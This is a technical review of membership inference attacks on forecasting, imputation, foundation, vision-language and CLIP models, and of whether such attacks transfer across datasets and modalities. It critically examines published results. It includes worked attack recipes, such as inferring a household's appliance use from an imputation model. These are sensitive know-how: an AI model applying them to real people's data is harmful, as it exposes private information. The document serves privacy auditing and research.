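| LiRA, using TS2Vec | 7.4% / 100% | 3.6% / 31% | 2.2% / 48% | 3.5% / 33% |
| LiRA, six signals | 9.1% / 100% | 3.8% / 32% | 2.3% / 48% | 4.2% / 34% |
| DTS, LSTM classifier | 23.3% / 96% | 3.0% / 30% | 6.3% / 56% | 4.8% / 34% |

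DTS is clearly the best attack on N-HiTS when tested on single windows, with an AUC of 0.884 on the EEG data. LiRA with six signals does only slightly better than LiRA with the best single signal. In most cases, the more accurate forecaster also leaks more about people.

Each run had only 20 non-members, so the zero false accusations are weak evidence of a low false positive rate. A new non-member would score higher than all 20 about once in 21 tries, so the person-level figures are closer to a TPR at 5% FPR than at 0%. Random guessing would score about 5% on the same measure. The N-HiTS figures on electricity also vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 20 to 27 percentage points.

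Online attackers need the candidates' data before they train their shadow models, which suits an auditor better than an outsider. In the offline setting, where the shadow models were trained on 40 other people, DTS found 2.1% of the EEG windows used to train N-HiTS, compared with 23.3% online, and 27% of the people, compared with 96% online. On the electricity data, no offline attack found more than 13% of members at the person level. LiRA with six signals had an offline AUC between 0.46 and 0.52, which is essentially chance. Johansson and colleagues suspect that shadow models trained on other people poorly predict how the target model behaves on the candidates' data.

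For N-HiTS on electricity data, lengthening the horizon from 5 to 80 readings generally made single windows easier to identify, perhaps because a longer forecast gives the attacker more errors to use. At the person level, DTS kept improving as the horizon grew, but the LiRA attacks peaked at a horizon of about 20. Koren and colleagues also found that the advantage of their features over MSE grew with the horizon for most models.

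Increasing the number of training users from 10 to 20 to 40 weakened the attacks on both windows and people. A utility's model trained on thousands of meters would therefore probably leak much less about each one, though nobody tested N-HiTS at that scale.

Johansson and colleagues also report strong person-level results when the attacker holds only a small fraction of a person's records, but that fraction understates how much the attacker knows. A random 5% of the 14,881 windows is 744 windows of 120 readings each, which together cover more than 99% of the series. It would be fairer to test an attacker who holds one continuous month of readings.

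### A window, or the person it came from

Johansson and colleagues took all their non-member windows from people outside the training set, so the members and non-members in their record-level test came from different people, just as those in the street-scene tests came from different cities.

Online LiRA corrects for one consequence of this by calibrating for how easy each person's windows are to forecast, so its results are much better evidence than a plain comparison of errors.

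Even with the correction, the ratio uses one window to measure whether the *person* was in the training data, because the IN models trained on all of the person's windows and the OUT models on none. An attacker with a high record-level score may therefore be unable to tell which months of a customer's readings the company used. Relative to the size of the readings, the N-HiTS target's errors were 60% larger for non-members than for members on EEGs and 40% larger on electricity, despite the early stopping. This is consistent with the model having learned patterns specific to the people in its training data.

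A cleaner experiment would hold back a random month from every training customer, along with every window that overlaps it, and compare the target model's errors on three groups: windows it trained on, held-back windows from the same customers, and windows from other customers. The gap between the first two groups would show memorisation of particular readings, and the gap between the last two would show familiarity with the customer. For EEGs, the held-back data should come from another recording session, because all of a patient's windows came from the same minute, with the same electrodes in the same places.

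### Comparing an imputation model with a reference

Smart-meter companies use imputation models to fill in missing readings. Taleb, Gazeau and Laurent (2025), in *A New Membership Inference Attack That Spots Memorization*, introduced an attack on such models that needs one reference model instead of many shadow models. Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026), in *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, extended it to more architectures. The attacker has a month of half-hourly readings x and proceeds as follows:

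1. The attacker hides one randomly placed day, 48 readings in all.
2. They ask the target model and the reference model, which did not train on x, to fill it in.
3. They measure each model's loss against the true readings, L_T(x) for the target and L_R(x) for the reference.
4. They compute R(x) = L_T(x) / L_R(x), and predict "member" if it is below a threshold.

The loss is dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches or compresses two series in time to align them as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. A peak of the right height that comes half an hour early therefore adds little to the loss.

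Suppose the hidden readings are 0, 0, 3, 0, because someone used the oven. The target model fills in 0, 2.4, 0, 0 and the reference model fills in 0, 1, 1, 0. DTW aligns the target's peak with the real one, so L_T is 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. The best alignment for the reference matches the 3 with one of its 1s and a 0 with the other, so L_R is 2 + 1 = 3. The ratio L_T/L_R is 0.2, which suggests that the target was trained on this household's readings. Comparing the readings one by one would have given losses of 5.4 and 3 and a ratio of 1.8, which would wrongly suggest that it was not.

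If both models have a loss of 0.1 on an empty flat, the ratio is 1, so the attacker predicts "non-member". An attacker who looked only at the target's loss would have considered the flat the more likely member, because 0.1 is less than 0.6.

One passage in the 2026 paper treats high ratios as the sign of membership, but in the paper's algorithm low ratios indicate membership. The suggested threshold has the same problem. It is the average ratio of known non-members plus some number of standard deviations, so labeling every ratio below it a member would misclassify most non-members. An attacker should subtract the standard deviations instead.

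Taleb and colleagues tested three attention-based models on readings from 5,567 London households. They also tested an autoencoder, which compresses a series and then rebuilds it, on ASHRAE meter readings from 1,479 buildings. In one scenario they trained the target model from scratch, and in the other they pretrained it on public data and fine-tuned it on private data. Each cell in the table gives the AUC and the TPR at 10% FPR.

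| Target model | From scratch, plain loss | From scratch, ratio | Fine-tuned, plain loss | Fine-tuned, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAITS (London) | 0.52 / 11% | 0.71 / 26% | 0.55 / 12% | 0.90 / 75% |
| iTransformer (London) | 0.53 / 9% | 0.65 / 19% | 0.53 / 10% | 0.85 / 72% |
| Transformer (London) | 0.50 / 10% | 0.68 / 25% | 0.50 / 10% | 0.90 / 73% |
| Autoencoder (ASHRAE) | 0.42 / 8% | 0.77 / 45% | 0.52 / 12% | 0.85 / 56% |

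The plain loss is nearly useless, but the ratio works well, especially after fine-tuning. In that case the reference model was trained on the same public data as the target, so most of the difference between them comes from the private data.

The random split into members and non-members makes these results more convincing than those for forecasting. Each household or building contributed one series, so testing whether a series was in the training data also tests whether its household or building was. But an FPR of 10% is high. If 1% of the households an attacker checked were members, even the attack on the fine-tuned SAITS would be correct for only about 7% of the households it flagged as members.

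Taleb and colleagues also say that the attacker needs no data similar to the target's. Their experiments do not test this, because the public and private sets are random parts of the same collection. An attacker with readings from another city might build a much worse reference.

### From membership to hidden peaks

Taleb and colleagues then tried to infer a customer's activity during 12 hours for which the attacker has no readings. The attacker has the customer's other readings, uses the imputation model to fill the gap, and looks for peaks in the output. A peak can show that someone was at home or used a particular appliance.

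Allowing an error of up to an hour, the attacker found 87% to 92% of the time steps at or near a peak (recall) from the three attention-based models, and 75% to 80% of the steps it marked as peaks were correct (precision). On identical models trained on other households, recall was 48% to 57% and precision was 40% to 45%. The comparison is biased towards higher scores for the target models, because Taleb and colleagues restricted it to series on which the membership attack had succeeded. They also did not report the precision an attacker would get by marking every time step as a peak, which could be fairly high for a household with several peaks in 12 hours.

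An attacker can use the membership score to decide which of these guesses to trust. Taleb and colleagues computed it on the visible part of each series, selected the quarter of series that looked most memorised, and then searched for peaks in a different part. Precision rose from 78% to 90%, which suggests that a model that has memorised one part of a customer's readings has often memorised others.

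The reported correlations of 0.57 to 0.71 between the membership score and the precision of peak inference are weaker support. Their p-values of 0.01 to 0.03 suggest only about 12 to 15 data points, although the collection contains thousands of series. Running the peak search with the comparison model on the same selected households would show whether their peaks were simply easier to guess.

### How much exposure helps a foundation model

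Time-series foundation models train on a very large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Researchers compare them on public benchmarks, which often come from the same archives as the training data. The membership question is therefore whether a model's score is inflated because it trained on the test data.

What counts as the same series is not always clear. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, mention a published electricity dataset that is a subset of another with its values divided by 1,000. Related series can also leak information. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the Moirai models are trained on Australian weather data that covers the period of an Australian electricity test.

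Li and colleagues tried to detect whether whole datasets had been in the training collections of six such models. A low loss is poor evidence of this, because a model can easily forecast a smooth seasonal series it has never trained on. Their method fine-tunes the model briefly on the dataset and measures how far the loss falls for a given change in the parameters. They reasoned that a model needs little adjustment to data it has already trained on. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the documented training data, the method scored 0.125. The plain loss scored 0.044, and ratios of the loss to a reference model's, inspired by LiRA, scored between −0.031 and 0.012.

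Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured how much the exposure helped in forecasting daily rainfall at US gauges. Some gauges were in the training files of the model Chronos, which they checked value by value, and others from the same network and years were not. Each group had about 300 windows, each with 512 days of input and 64 days to forecast.

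Four sizes of Chronos did slightly worse on gauges in their training data than on other gauges. The training gauges were harder to forecast, and five models from other families also did worse on them, although those models' published training data don't include them. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues found that the largest advantage from training on a gauge consistent with the data was 5.2% of the loss, or 5.7% if nearby gauges count as one. Four membership scores had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.50. The study would reliably have detected only a true advantage of 11.5% or more, so the bound is low partly because the observed difference favored gauges outside the training data. The bound also excludes any benefit from learning general patterns in American weather, which would apply to both groups of gauges.

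Yang and colleagues avoided the shortcut of using rainfall recorded after the model's release as the non-members. Chronos predicted the newer data better, by about twice the difference between the two groups of gauges, and a simple description of the rainfall could partly separate older from newer data without any model.

Yang and colleagues then planted copies of windows in a training set and continued training six models. Exact copies became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures in every model except Moirai, where they were still undetectable after 320. The threshold for the 46-million-parameter Chronos was 20. After 320 exposures, the membership scores that had failed on the rain gauges reached AUCs of at least 0.99 against this model. Yang and colleagues estimate that each day of these records appeared only about once in Chronos's original training.

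Much of the contrast with N-HiTS and the LSTM probably comes from how often the models saw the same readings. N-HiTS and the LSTM trained on data from 20 people for up to 50 passes, and each pass could include the same reading in 120 windows. But even one exposure to a test series can be harmful. TimesFM also learned from planted near-copies and mixtures of series, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which Moirai's forecasts on most affected benchmarks were less accurate after it was retrained without the benchmark data.

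### What protection costs in forecast accuracy

Johansson and colleagues trained N-HiTS on the electricity data with DP-SGD. With the most noise, the TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 7.1% to 3.3% for DTS and from 3.3% to 1.9% for LiRA with six signals, while the forecasts' mean absolute error rose by 19%. They report no ε. They tested DP-SGD only against attacks on single windows, so it remains unknown whether it would stop the much stronger attacks on whole persons.

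Overlapping windows also complicate the guarantee. Standard DP-SGD accounting protects one training example, but a single reading can appear in 120 of them. Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting*, point out that ignoring this overstates the protection, while assuming that every window contains the sensitive reading understates it. They calculate the chance that a randomly drawn window includes a given reading,

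r = (L + H) / (T − H + 1),

and base the guarantee on that. With Johansson and colleagues' window sizes, r is about 0.8%.

Schuchardt and colleagues trained four forecasters on road traffic data. The most accurate, DeepAR, had a forecast error of 0.124 without privacy, 0.142 at ε = 2 and 0.157 at ε = 0.5 (lower is better). A simple seasonal forecast scored 0.251, so the private model was still useful. But these guarantees cover only a single reading. Schuchardt and colleagues also extend them to longer stretches, which make r larger. To hide whether a household was in the training data at all, the guarantee would have to cover its entire series. Every window from that household would then be sensitive, and drawing short windows at random would add no protection.

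## Moving one attack between datasets and modalities

Building an attack takes time and often many shadow models, so researchers would like to reuse one attack on other datasets and other modalities (kinds of data, such as text, images and sound). When they report that an attack "transfers", they may mean any of three things:

- The attacker trains an attack classifier on the outputs of one model and applies it unchanged to another model.
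- The attacker keeps the recipe but rebuilds the attack for the new data, usually with new shadow models and a new attack classifier.
- The attacker computes the same statistic, such as the loss, on models of different kinds of data.

Only reusing a trained classifier tests whether members leave the same trace in both datasets or modalities. A recipe can work on street scenes and on speech even if members look completely different in the two, because the attacker relearns how members differ from non-members each time. A statistic is easy to compute on a new model, but its threshold may not carry over.

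The experiments with mismatched shadow recommenders and with shadow models trained on other street scenes tested reused attack classifiers, but each stayed within one kind of data. When Sun and colleagues adapted text and video attacks to audio, they reused the attacks' procedures and statistics.

### Trained classifiers on other models and datasets

Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, called attack models "largely transferable". They used four simple kinds of classifier: decision trees, k-nearest neighbours, logistic regression and naive Bayes. They tried all 64 combinations of these as target, shadow model and attack classifier on each dataset. The seven datasets were income records, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and four versions of a set of shopping records, with 10 to 100 classes.

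Against a decision tree trained on the 20-class shopping records, the attack's accuracy ranged from 66% to 89% and was above 80% in 11 of the 16 combinations. On five of the seven datasets, the most accurate attack used a shadow model of a different kind from the target, but using the target's own kind for all three roles was never more than 0.16 percentage points less accurate.

Truex and colleagues conclude, mainly by comparing standard deviations, that the target matters most and the attacker's own choices matter relatively little. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of attack accuracy averaged 6.4 percentage points when the kind of target was fixed, compared with 12.3 when the kind of shadow model was fixed and 13.7 when the kind of attack classifier was fixed.

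The 6.4-point standard deviation is an average over four kinds of target, including naive Bayes, where accuracy hardly varied because every attack was close to chance. The attacker's choices mattered a good deal when the target was vulnerable. For decision trees, the most exposed targets, the standard deviation works out at about 12 points. For example, when the shadow model was a logistic regression and the target was a decision tree, a naive Bayes attack classifier was 91% accurate and a decision-tree attack classifier only 60%.

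The claim also applies only "provided that targets are trained on the same dataset". Truex and colleagues moved the attack between kinds of model but not between kinds of data. The closest they came to changing the data was adding random noise to the shadow records, which lowered accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10 and had little effect on the shopping records.

In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained an attack on one dataset and used it against models trained on others. Their attack classifier receives only the target's three highest probabilities, in descending order, so it doesn't matter how many classes the target has or what they mean. For example, a photograph might get 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005, and a news article 0.97, 0.02 and 0.004, which are nearly the same input to the attack classifier.

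The attack on a CIFAR-100 model had a precision and recall of 0.95 whether the shadow model was trained on photographs of faces or on CIFAR-100. The attack on a classifier of news articles had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.92 with a shadow model trained on shopping records, compared with 0.88 and 0.86 with one trained on news articles. The attack also worked between news articles and CIFAR-100 photographs in both directions. It did not work between handwritten digits and 10-class shopping records, and a plot of those models' outputs showed no clear separation between members and non-members.

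This is direct evidence that a trained attack classifier can transfer from images to text. But the CIFAR-100 model had overfitted severely, with a gap of 78 percentage points between its training and test accuracy. Almost any measure of confidence would distinguish members from non-members in such a model, so the result is probably weak evidence about models that generalise well.

*ML-Leaks* also reports that the highest probability alone had an AUC above 0.8 on several datasets, but no single threshold, such as 50%, worked on all of them. Salem and colleagues therefore set a new threshold for each target model. They queried the model with 1,000 random inputs, treated these as non-members, and placed the threshold so that about 10% of them scored above it.

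Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, reused one attack classifier across language models. They note that anyone can produce unlimited training data for an attack by fine-tuning models on texts they choose, since they then know which texts are members. They trained the classifier on statistics of each token's predicted probabilities, using only transformers, the standard design for language models. Without further training, it reached AUCs of 0.963 on Mamba, 0.972 on RWKV-4 and 0.936 on RecurrentGemma, which have different architectures. It also reached 0.865 on code, despite being trained only on prose.

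Ilić and colleagues call this an invariant signature of memorisation. Simple likelihood-based attacks also transferred well, so the signature may consist largely of the unusually high probability that a fine-tuned model gives to its training texts. The result concerns fine-tuning, not pretraining on a very large collection.

### FiMMIA on image, video and audio models

Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2026), in *FiMMIA*, attack language models that also accept images, video or sound. Each sample consists of a question and answer together with an image, a video or a recording. The attack works as follows:

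1. The attacker fine-tunes a copy of a model on a dataset and keeps the original for comparison.
2. They make 24 altered "neighbours" of each sample. They replace, delete, duplicate or swap random words, six times each, and leave the image, video or recording as it is.
3. For each neighbour k, they compute the change in loss and the change in meaning,

   ΔLₖ = L − L′ₖ and Δeₖ = e − e′ₖ,

   where L is the model's loss and e is an embedding of the text from a separate model.
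4. They standardise the loss change, (ΔLₖ − μ)/σ, with a mean and standard deviation computed for each model and dataset.
5. They train a neural network, the detector, to tell whether a pair of changes came from the fine-tuned copy or from the original.
6. To test another model, they average the detector's output over the 24 neighbours.

In an invented example, swapping two words might raise the fine-tuned model's loss from 0.2 to 1.4 and the original model's from 0.9 to 1.5. ΔL is then −1.2 for the fine-tuned model and −0.6 for the original. The detector uses the embedding change to measure how much the edit altered the meaning, since a large rise in loss is less surprising after a drastic edit.

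Emelyanov and colleagues used 18 datasets from MERA, a Russian benchmark. They trained each detector on one model and tested it on that model and on others of the same modality. The averages below exclude tests on the model the detector was trained on.

| Modality | Same model, AUC | Different model, AUC | Different model, average | Number of transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.962–0.997 | 0.658–0.995 | 0.87 | 30 |
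| Video | 0.959–1.000 | 0.536–1.000 | 0.85 | 12 |
| Audio | 0.877–1.000 | 0.613–0.760 | 0.69 | 2 |

The AUC depends on the direction of transfer. It was 0.637 for a detector trained on the video model LLaVA-NeXT-Video and tested on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 0.917 in the reverse direction. Four scores are below 0.65 (0.536, 0.562, 0.613 and 0.637), although the paper states that all are above it.

Some figures at a low FPR are also doubtful. For the transfer with an AUC of 0.536, the paper gives a TPR of 60% at 5% FPR. A TPR that high implies an AUC of at least 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, so the two numbers can't both be right.

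None of these transfers crosses modalities; for example, nobody applied the image detector to an audio model. Emelyanov and colleagues reused only the procedure across modalities, and even then they edited just the text.

The detector compares two versions of a model on the same samples, so it cannot benefit from a distribution shift between members and non-members, which is an unusual strength of the design. But fine-tuning on a Russian quiz with a fixed answer format probably lowers the loss on every question of that kind, including questions the model never trained on. Emelyanov and colleagues acknowledge that adapting models to such an unfamiliar domain may have raised the AUCs. Testing the detector on the fine-tuned model's training questions and on held-back questions from the same dataset would show whether it recognises individual samples.

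They also applied a detector trained on the Russian data to four models and three English image datasets, and compared its results with those of MM-DETECT, another contamination test. They report almost complete agreement. But under their rule, which treats a dataset as leaked if the detector flags more than 10% of its samples, the two methods agree in about 7 of 12 cases, little better than chance. The true membership was unknown, so the test is weak evidence for or against the detector.

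The paper's finding about existing benchmarks is better supported. Emelyanov and colleagues built blind baselines from colours, textures and word counts, and compared them with the best published attacks.

| Benchmark | Best published attack, AUC | Blind baseline, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 (text) | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| WikiMIA-hard (text) | 0.640 | 0.577 |
| VL-MIA-Text, 64 tokens | 0.993 | 0.955 |
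| VL-MIA-Flickr (images) | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| VL-MIA-DALL-E (images) | 0.840 | 0.999 |

In the DALL-E benchmark, an image generator made the non-members, so a classifier only has to recognise generated pictures. LAION-MI, another image benchmark, had almost no such differences between members and non-members, and the blind baseline found 1.1% of its members at 1% FPR. An attack that does well on several of the other benchmarks may therefore only have found a different shortcut in each.

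### Text attacks on vision-language models

*Lost in Modality* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2026) applies six attacks designed for text to four models that read an image and a question together: two versions of DeepSeek-VL and two of InternVL. Four of the attacks use, respectively, the loss, the loss relative to a reference model, the loss relative to the text's compressed length, and the probabilities of the least likely tokens (Min-K%). The other two are Min-K%++, and ReCaLL, which measures how a text's probability changes when a known non-member precedes it.

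The members were questions from the training split of ScienceQA, a collection of illustrated science questions that the developers report using. Tong and colleagues compared them with two sets of non-members: ScienceQA's test split and AI2D, a collection of questions about scientific diagrams. They ran every attack with and without the image.

With non-members from ScienceQA, all 48 AUCs were between 0.473 and 0.530, so the attacks did about as well as random guessing. Tong and colleagues suggest that the models may also have trained on some of the test questions, which would hide a real difference. With non-members from AI2D, the AUCs ranged from 0.286 to 0.715.

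Adding the image often lowered the AUC in the comparison with AI2D. For DeepSeek-VL, Min-K%'s AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.409. Tong and colleagues interpret such drops as the image masking the membership signal. But for InternVL 1.5, Min-K%'s AUC fell from 0.501 to 0.286, which becomes 0.714 if the attacker reverses the predictions, so the image made the two groups easier to separate.

Since the attacks failed within ScienceQA, the separation from AI2D probably reflects the difference between the two collections. The separation would also mislead an attacker who reused a threshold from text-only inputs, because its direction on the same statistic reversed when the model received the image.

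### One recipe for three kinds of generator

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Framework for All*, propose a single recipe for models that turn text into text, text into images, or images into text. They start from the observation that a generative model's outputs roughly follow the distribution of its training data. The attacker collects outputs from the target and some known non-members, converts both into vectors in one shared space, and estimates how each group is distributed there. For a candidate with vector z, the test is in outline

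Λ(z) = p_outputs(z) / p_non-members(z),

and a high ratio suggests membership. The attacker needs only the target's outputs, which makes the method much easier to move between modalities than one based on token probabilities. According to the abstract, it outperforms attacks built for a single kind of model, on both fine-tuning and pretraining data.

The formula also shows that the method's success depends heavily on the choice of non-members. LiRA compares how a model behaves when trained with and without one particular example, but this ratio measures which of two groups the example more closely resembles. Suppose a company fine-tunes an image generator on 10,000 portraits and the attacker's known non-members are landscapes. Any portrait would then get a high ratio, including portraits the company never used. If the known non-members were portraits from the same source, the two distributions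 would be nearly identical, and the ratio could identify members only where the generator reproduces something specific to them.

### CLIP before and after matching

Experiments on CLIP show that that choice can have a large effect. CLIP converts images and captions into vectors in the same space and learns to give matching pairs similar vectors. The basic attack measures the cosine similarity between the vectors of an image and its caption, and predicts "member" if it is high.

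Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, ran the same attacks in two settings. In the first, which copies earlier studies, the target model was trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image–caption pairs from the web, and the non-members came from three other collections. For the second, Gomez trained a new CLIP model of the same size on about 400 million pairs from CommonPool. The non-members were pairs from the same shuffled collection, set aside before training. Each table cell gives the AUC and the TPR at 1% FPR.

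| Attack | Non-members from other collections | Matched non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline (caption words only) | 0.984 / 96.0% | 0.501 / 1.0% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.759 / 7.6% | 0.511 / 1.1% |
| Similarity over altered images | 0.790 / 9.2% | 0.513 / 1.0% |
| Weakly supervised classifier | 0.935 / 73.8% | 0.501 / 0.9% |
| Dropout at query time | 0.983 / 90.3% | 0.526 / 0.6% |
| Loss and gradient | 0.888 / 83.7% | 0.535 / 1.8% |

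The weakly supervised attack trains on known non-members and on pairs that look like members, so in the first setting it could simply learn to tell the collections apart. Gomez included the dropout attack, a standard method for detecting unfamiliar data, to make this point, and it was the best real attack before matching.

The target model changed along with the non-members, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. This probably matters little, since the two models had the same architecture, were trained on similar amounts of data and performed almost equally well on 38 other tasks. Testing the LAION model on pairs held back from LAION would have shown whether the change of model mattered.

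Gomez concludes that only the attack based on loss and gradient, which needs the model's parameters, still beats chance after matching. But with 27,000 pairs in each group, the margin of error on an AUC is about 0.005, so the dropout and cosine attacks also seem to beat chance slightly. None of the three attacks would be useful in practice.

Besides matching, the amount of training data also matters. Gomez argues that one pair's influence on the model is proportional to T/N, where T is the number of passes through the data and N is the number of pairs. The gap Δ between members' and non-members' average similarity, measured in standard deviations, should shrink at the same rate. If similarities follow bell curves, the AUC is again Φ(Δ/√2).

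With matched non-members and 32 passes, the cosine attack's AUC was 0.941 for a model trained on 4 million pairs, 0.625 for 40 million and 0.511 for 400 million. If we start from the 40-million result and divide Δ by ten, the formula predicts 0.513 for 400 million pairs, very close to the measured value. Multiplying Δ by ten instead gives 0.999 for 4 million pairs, which is too high, perhaps because the standard deviation differs between models. Still, an attack's success on a model trained on less data is poor evidence that it will work on one trained on much more, even when the architecture, data source and statistic are the same.

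### Which kinds of transfer have direct evidence

The most direct evidence that an attack can transfer comes from trained attack classifiers. They have transferred to other kinds of model trained on the same data, to language models with different architectures, and between photograph classifiers and news article classifiers. But in each case the original and target models returned the same kind of output, and the clearest successes involved overfitted or fine-tuned models.

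Researchers have successfully rebuilt attack recipes for new datasets and modalities many times, which shows that the ideas are general but not that members leave a common trace. The evidence is weakest for single statistics. Some seemed to work on vision-language models and on CLIP, but had little or no success once members and non-members came from the same source and the training set was large.

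As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested one trained attack across recommenders, segmentation models and speech models. The attack classifiers take the difference between two lists of items for recommenders, a map of losses for segmentation models, and counts of wrong words for speech models, so a fair test would first need a shared input. One candidate is the target's error on an example, measured in standard deviations from the mean error of models not trained on that example. Researchers could train a classifier on these scores from segmentation models and apply it unchanged to speech models, with members and non-members split at random in both.
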